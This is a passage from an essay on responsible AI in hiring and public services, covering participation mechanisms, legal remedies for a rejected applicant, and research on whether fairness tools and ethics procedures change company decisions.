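Utah's first prescription pilot shows what can happen when a state doesn't consult experts. Since January 2026, the pilot has allowed an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it and that each renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that such agreements are controlled tests, in which a company has to show that its AI is safe before physicians review less. This reasonably answers the safety concern, but not the complaint about consultation. If the state had asked the board in 2025, it might have suggested better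 thresholds for passing these tests.

### How campaign groups can intervene

Campaign groups can bring regulators cases that no individual would. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American group, complained to the FTC about HireVue, whose software analysed job applicants' faces in video interviews. The FTC did not announce a case, but in January 2021 HireVue said it had dropped facial analysis. The company gave its own reasons for the change, so the complaint may have been only part of the pressure.

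Civil society groups can also go to court. In 2020 a group of Dutch organisations, including the trade union federation FNV, persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud. The judges found that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. Few of the people it flagged could have afforded such a case, and many didn't know they had been flagged.

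Influencing the rules in advance is cheaper than acting afterwards. The Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on the draft form for assessing effects on fundamental rights. A carers' charity could ask for the form to include a question about career gaps. If the Commission added it, every council with a hiring tool would have to answer it. Campaign groups also have seats on the Act's Advisory Forum, which can only advise. In November its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs.

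### Informed, consulted or able to decide

People affected by a system can have three degrees of influence. They may be *informed* that it exists and how it works, *consulted* before somebody else decides, or given *power to decide*, alone or with others. Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a classic article on American city planning, classed consultation as a form of tokenism when nothing guarantees that anyone will act on what people say.

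Public *algorithm registers*, which Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in 2020, tell people what each listed system is for, what data it uses and how people oversee it. Cath and Jansen object in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the two registers covered only a few systems and could make contested technology look harmless. Registers are most useful if they are complete, because outsiders can't tell when a system has been left out. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require vendors of hiring tools to register them in an EU database, and public bodies to register their use. Private employers won't have to register their use, so the carer could find out that the tool exists but not that the shop she applied to uses it.

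A *community jury* is a form of consultation in which a small group of people hears from experts, questions them, discusses the issue and makes recommendations. In 2019 two British juries of 18 people each spent five days on how much accuracy they would give up to get explanations of an AI system's decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in artificial intelligence* (2021). The jurors preferred accuracy for medical decisions, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much, partly because explanations help people do better next time and spot bias. The juries revealed a distinction that an opinion poll would probably have missed, but no employer had to follow their advice.

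*Works councils*, which employees elect to represent them, can have real power. In Germany, an employer needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting people to hire, and since 2021 the law has explicitly included guidelines drawn up with AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. It could refuse a ranking that penalises career gaps, provided the ranking counts as a selection guideline. Applicants can't vote for the council, but some of the employees who can will have cared for a parent, which is one reason people have career gaps.

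### Does participation change anything?

*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that gave people a direct say in an algorithm. A charity in Pittsburgh had to decide which organisations should receive donated food, weighing need against the distance volunteers had to drive. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a small model of their own preferences, and the algorithm counted each model's choice as a vote on every donation. The researchers found that the algorithm distributed food more fairly, and that the exercise revealed inconsistencies in the staff's earlier decisions. Everyone involved wanted the food to reach people, but applicants competing for 40 jobs would have more to disagree about.

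Such power is unusual. Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), and found that most efforts amounted to consultation. Groves and colleagues conducted 12 interviews about commercial AI labs for *Going Public* (2023). Interviewees thought participation was worthwhile but expensive, and said their companies had little incentive to be open about it. The labs' efforts were piecemeal and gave participants no power to decide. Both samples are small, but the findings are consistent with the scarcity of tools that affected people can use themselves.

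Critics call the result "participation-washing". Sloane and colleagues point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that much participation is work, often unpaid or unacknowledged, such as labelling images or correcting a system's mistakes. A consultation can be work too. If the vendor invites ten carers to a workshop, it gets a day of expert advice and a photograph it can use for publicity. Paying the carers €200 each would cost €2,000.

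Paying carers doesn't give them influence. The vendor can reasonably object that nobody elected the ten carers, and that it will be liable if following their advice breaks the law. But it could let them decide limited questions, such as whether the tool may use employment dates, and promise to answer everything else in writing. An outsider can then check whether the product changed. If nothing has changed after three workshops, the carers would do better to talk to a journalist or a lawyer.

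### What the rejected applicant can do

Suppose the carer lives in the EU, applied to a private employer in late 2026 and suspects that software rejected her. She has several options.

1. **Ask the employer for her data and an explanation.** Under the GDPR it normally has a month to reply. If the decision was automated, she is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that this means an intelligible account of how the system used her data, so a complicated formula isn't enough.
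2. **Ask for a person to reconsider.** If the employer replies that its recruiters decide, she can point to a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the employer seems to do with its cut-off.
3. **Complain to the data protection authority.** This is free, and if the authority doesn't respond within three months she can go to court.
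4. **Take a discrimination claim to an equality body, a union or a lawyer.** Deadlines can be short. In Germany she normally has two months from the rejection.
5. **Complain to the market surveillance authority.** Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may do so. For now this helps only if the tool broke a rule that already applies, for example by analysing her emotions on video.

The discrimination claim could bring her compensation, but it is the hardest to prove. Being a carer is not in itself a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, so she would probably argue that penalising career gaps disadvantages women. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied, and 200 of the 240 applicants with gaps are women. If the tool penalises every gap equally, about 93 women and 107 men reach the top 200. The women's selection rate is 0.87 times the men's, which would pass the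 four-fifths test. She should therefore ask the court to look at the penalty for gaps rather than the overall selection rates, because five out of six of the people it harms are women.

She doesn't have these figures, and the employer may refuse to provide them. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired instead, but that a judge may hold it against the employer if it refuses to disclose anything. A charity that collected the stories of 50 rejected carers would have a better chance of showing a pattern, and EU countries can let such groups file data protection complaints on their own initiative.

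When its high-risk rules start to apply, the AI Act will add a right for a job applicant to get an explanation from the employer, unless the tool is old enough to be exempt. She will be able to ask what part the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even if a recruiter made the final choice, but it doesn't entitle her to a new decision. Her right to complain is weaker still, because the authority must take her complaint into account but needn't rule on her case. Relying on complaints also misses people who never learn that software rejected them, as New York City found with its hiring law.

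In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday for discrimination in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Those rulings took more than two years and did not decide whether the software discriminates. The carer needs a job sooner than that, so her first letter should ask the employer to have a person read her application.

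## Do these methods change what organisations do?

If the employer agrees to have a person read the carer's application, that helps one applicant. Methods such as bias tests and impact assessments should make her letter unnecessary, but only if a company adopts the method, the method changes a decision, and the new decision reduces harm. For example, the vendor might install a fairness toolkit, delete employment dates because of what the toolkit reveals, and so get more carers to an interview.

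Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. The toolkit may run every night without anyone reading the results, and deleting the dates achieves little if the model can infer the gap from other information. Suppose 60 of 100 vendors adopt a toolkit, 20 of those change their product because of it, and 10 of those changes help applicants. A survey would find 60% adoption, although only 10% of vendors had made a change that helped applicants. Researchers know a fair amount about whether organisations adopt these methods, much less about whether the methods change decisions, and very little about whether they reduce harm.

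### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two included a controlled experiment. We therefore know mainly what practitioners say about their own work, and those who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

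The participants were mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the fairness toolkits they discuss. This doesn't seem to have softened the review, since much of it is unflattering to companies.

The reviewers did find progress. In the early studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in recent studies are much more aware of these issues. The most convincing evidence comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so a change in who took part can't explain the result. The practitioners had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

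Companies have also created jobs for this work, such as responsible AI engineer. Developers in early studies described finding bias "by happenstance", while some teams now have regular procedures for fairness testing. A few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Many participants in studies before 2022 had never heard of the toolkits that researchers showed them, but since 2023 many have been using such toolkits and adapting them to their own products. Some of this increase may come from how studies recruit participants, because people in the new jobs are easy for researchers to find and are likely to know the tools.

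Companies' support for responsible AI has not kept up with their awareness of it. A manager can sincerely believe in fairness and still refuse two more weeks of testing. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, researchers reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, though a count of papers doesn't show how many companies have this problem. The complaint appears in 2019 and still appears in 2025, although much else has changed. Teams are short of staff and have to fit their tests into other people's deadlines, so some check for bias only superficially. Start-ups have the most difficulty.

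### How people misuse the tools

Researchers find a lack of expertise about as often as a lack of support, even among people whose job is responsible AI. Deng and colleagues describe several mistakes that can make a tool worse than having no tool.

One way to try to deal with bias is to delete the sensitive detail. In the hiring case, the vendor's engineers might remove applicants' sex from the data. But a tool that penalises career gaps would still disadvantage women. The engineers would also lose the information they need to compare selection rates for men and women, so they would find this disadvantage harder to notice.

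Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. If a biased model has a 30% chance of passing any one measure, and a team tries ten unrelated measures, the chance of at least one pass is 97%. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that the model passes. Teams can prevent this by choosing the measure before the test and recording the choice.

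People misread explanation tools too. In one experiment, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and found reasons to accept suspicious behaviour by a model. Similarly, an engineer at the vendor might see from such a chart that recent experience affects the ranking most. The engineer might think this sensible for a customer-service job and not notice that it explains why carers rank low.

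After a misused test, a vendor may tell the employer in good faith that its tool is fair, whereas a vendor that has never tested its tool at least knows that it hasn't.

### Few tools come with evidence that they work

The makers of these tools seldom provide evidence that would help a buyer choose. Of the 226 tools that Kuehnert and colleagues collected, only 82 (36.3%) came with any sign of validation. Even that count is generous, because it includes tools whose developers had only tested their code or worked through a hypothetical case, as the developers of model cards did with two invented examples. Other researchers may have tested some of the remaining tools later, but a busy team is unlikely to look for their papers.

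Most checks also test a tool's usability rather than its effectiveness, and a tool that people find easy to use may still leave the product unchanged. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found only four publications that directly discussed effectiveness. Two reported early evidence, both about guides for running a workshop, and one of those trials took place in a classroom.

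*The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) examined 17 earlier reviews with a focus on health and found no agreed indicators for judging whether the methods succeed. In one of those reviews, fewer than a third of the methods directly addressed how to evaluate their own implementation. For the hiring tool, though, an indicator is easy to find. The vendor could count how many applicants with career gaps reach an interview before and after it adopts a method.

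### Experiments on decisions

Field experiments can get closer to real decisions than interviews do. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from details in a job application. Most were taking an intensive university course, and the others were freelancers. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups.

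| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training data from an unrepresentative sample | This was the comparison group |
| Data without that flaw | Predictions were less biased, and the engineers worked longer |
| Flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Predictions were more accurate, but mainly because they varied less, not because they were less biased |
| Flawed data, the reminder and a short technical guide | Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it and did worse than those who got only the reminder |

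The researchers knew everyone's true maths score, so they did not have to rely on biased recruiters to decide who was qualified. They also found no evidence that women or minorities wrote less biased programs. For the vendor, this suggests that replacing the old recruiters' decisions with better data would help more than sending engineers a memo about fairness. The experiment measured the programs' predictions, which were not used to decide whether anyone got or lost a job.

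*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a large experiment at a company where bias training improved employees' attitudes but had no significant effect on their decisions. Reminding developers of the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers either.

A more recent experiment had better results, though on an earlier step, identifying possible harms. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 29 practitioners as they filled in an assessment form based on Microsoft's. Most had no special interest in responsible AI. Some saw ordinary AI-generated stories about possible harms, while others saw more vivid ones, designed to be surprising, severe and relevant to their own project. In one vivid story, software postponed repairs to a lift because only one employee, who was disabled, used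 it. Practitioners who saw the vivid stories spent ten times as long looking for harms and identified five times as many new categories of harm.

This is a large effect on attention, and attention is the right place to start with people who would otherwise skip the form. But the researchers didn't follow the participants' products, and they say lasting changes of attitude would take years to observe. Vivid stories may also draw attention to the wrong harms. The software selects the most severe ones, while the harm to carers is undramatic. At one employer, 18 people miss a shortlist and never find out why.

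Evidence about harm would have to come from measuring outcomes directly, as researchers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment when they measured factories' emissions. New York's bias audits can't provide it, because employers largely decide which results become public. The vendor could provide some by giving a corrected version of its tool to 150 of its 300 customers, chosen at random, and comparing how many applicants with career gaps each group interviews. The other 150 would get the correction six months later if it worked. The vendor doesn't yet know whether the correction helps, and releasing it to everyone at once would make this harder to find out, so making some customers wait isn't necessarily unfair.

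### Why an expected law helps

Teams that want more staff or time have to persuade whoever controls the budget. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners use four main arguments: the work could take less effort, it protects profits and reputation in the long run, customers want it, and the law requires it or soon will.

The legal argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on the manager's values. If a company can't sell its product without a bias test, the test becomes a routine requirement, like an electrical safety check. The argument also works before a law applies, because companies that expect scrutiny write policies, create jobs and set money aside. Practitioners ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared their priorities, probably largely because of the GDPR.

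An expected law loses some of this power if it keeps being delayed. An ethics officer who won a budget in 2025 by pointing to the EU's high-risk rules may have had to defend that budget when lawmakers postponed them.

Even a law already in force doesn't guarantee good work. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where rules on privacy or discrimination have existed for years, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Deng and colleagues see a parallel with American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures that courts accepted as signs of diligence, even when the underlying practices stayed the same. The reviewers recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. The vendor would then have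 to explain why it kept the employment dates after a test showed that carers ranked lower.

### Checkbox ethics, ethics washing and routine

Some critics of this paperwork accuse companies of ethics washing. Others complain of "checkbox ethics", where staff complete a procedure without thinking about it. This can happen even in a company that means well.

In 2023, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates, training and a helpful governance team. They still found people treating ethics as a checkbox exercise. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed the forms after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about ethical concerns, the immediate answer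 was that the project had none. The study covered only one organisation, but that organisation had done most of what the guides recommend.

Ethics washing is harder to establish because it depends on motive. Deng and colleagues cite research on companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and practitioners worried that arguing for ethics work on grounds of profit makes it superficial. But a company can also adopt a narrow version of a principle without meaning to. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* describes how a value narrows as people put it into practice, and suggests asking how easily the narrowing can be reversed and how well it responds to outsiders' complaints. Asking these questions is more practical than guessing at motives. If the vendor has reduced "fairness" to equal selection rates for men and women, a carers' charity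 can complain about career gaps and see whether the definition changes.

Defenders of paperwork can reply that safety practices usually spread by becoming routine. Pilots don't need to feel strongly about a checklist to run through it before each take-off. A routine also continues after the enthusiast who introduced it has left. In some recent studies, fairness testing had become a habit for developers whose employers supported it, and practitioners had adapted fairness checklists to fit their daily work.

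Studies of surgical safety checklists have had mixed results. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% at eight hospitals that introduced a short checklist. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths after hospitals across Ontario adopted such checklists. This may be because many staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was supposed to start.

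The reply therefore holds only for routines that can change the outcome, and the simplest check is to count how often they do. If the vendor completes its fairness form for 50 releases in a row and never alters or delays one, the form probably affects fewer than 6% of releases (at the 95% confidence level). The form probably contains the wrong questions or is completed too late, although the products might all have been fine. Publishing this count gives outsiders a much better reason to trust a company than publishing the form does.

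### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

Most of this research assumes a gap between companies' principles and their practices. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) gives five explanations for the gap, including divisions between disciplines and an excess of tools. *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* (Sadek, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) concludes that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice", partly because of abstract wording, conflicting values and a lack of people inside companies to argue for the guidelines.

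Other researchers think it is wrong to picture a gap between principles and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that a gap suggests two separate, fixed sides with a bridge from one to the other. They studied three start-ups that were working on both their principles and their practices, and found that the two developed together and kept changing. *Responsible AI* (2026) makes the related objection that people treat value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise, when the tension between them needs continuing attention.

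Do-Ngoc and Carmel make the most useful version of this argument in their November 2026 study of the use of AI against human trafficking. They describe four points at which an ethical concern can get lost, rather than a single gap. The hiring examples below are not from their study.

| Where the concern gets lost | In the interviews | In the hiring case | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recognises it | Someone involved in data-driven investigations had little to say about the risk of racial profiling | The vendor never thinks of carers | People with other knowledge, including those affected, help to define the problem |
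| Something else outweighs it | An investigator put finding victims ahead of privacy | Managers prefer a closer match with past recruiters | The company records who made the trade-off and why |
| Nobody acts on it | A developer wanted to work alongside future users but had no money for it; another thought ethics was the user's job | The engineer can't delay Friday's release | Staff get time and authority, and everyone knows who is responsible |
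| It doesn't last | A model that took a broader view of who is vulnerable found few users | The next version of the tool uses employment dates again | Someone has the job and the budget to maintain the change |

Some concerns did change what organisations built. One organisation built a chatbot for people who might be experiencing exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, resets after two hours without activity and includes a button for leaving quickly. Another team decided not to collect workers' photographs, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great. Someone who reviews only what a system contains could easily miss a decision like that.

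The table is more useful for deciding what to do than the idea of a single gap, because a training course might help with the first row but would not help an engineer who already sees the problem and can't delay the release. However, Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch anyone build a system or interview anyone affected by the systems.

There is also evidence for the older picture. Cools (2025), in *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, interviewed 22 experts at the BBC about transparency and explainability and found a discernible gap. Even critics of the gap metaphor accept that there is a problem. One of them writes in a later paper, *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), that technical methods address only a small part of the barriers, which run through whole organisations.

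Both sides can be right about different principles. "Be fair" means little until somebody applies it to career gaps, so the vendor partly defines its principle when it builds the tool. Once the vendor has promised to meet its 95% threshold for applicants with career gaps, a result of 25% is plainly a large gap between promise and practice. Giving up the idea of such a gap would be convenient for companies, because a principle that always develops along with the practice can never be broken. The vendor should be free to revise its promise, but it should publish the old version, the new one and its reasons, so that the carer can tell whether the vendor learned something or just lowered the target.
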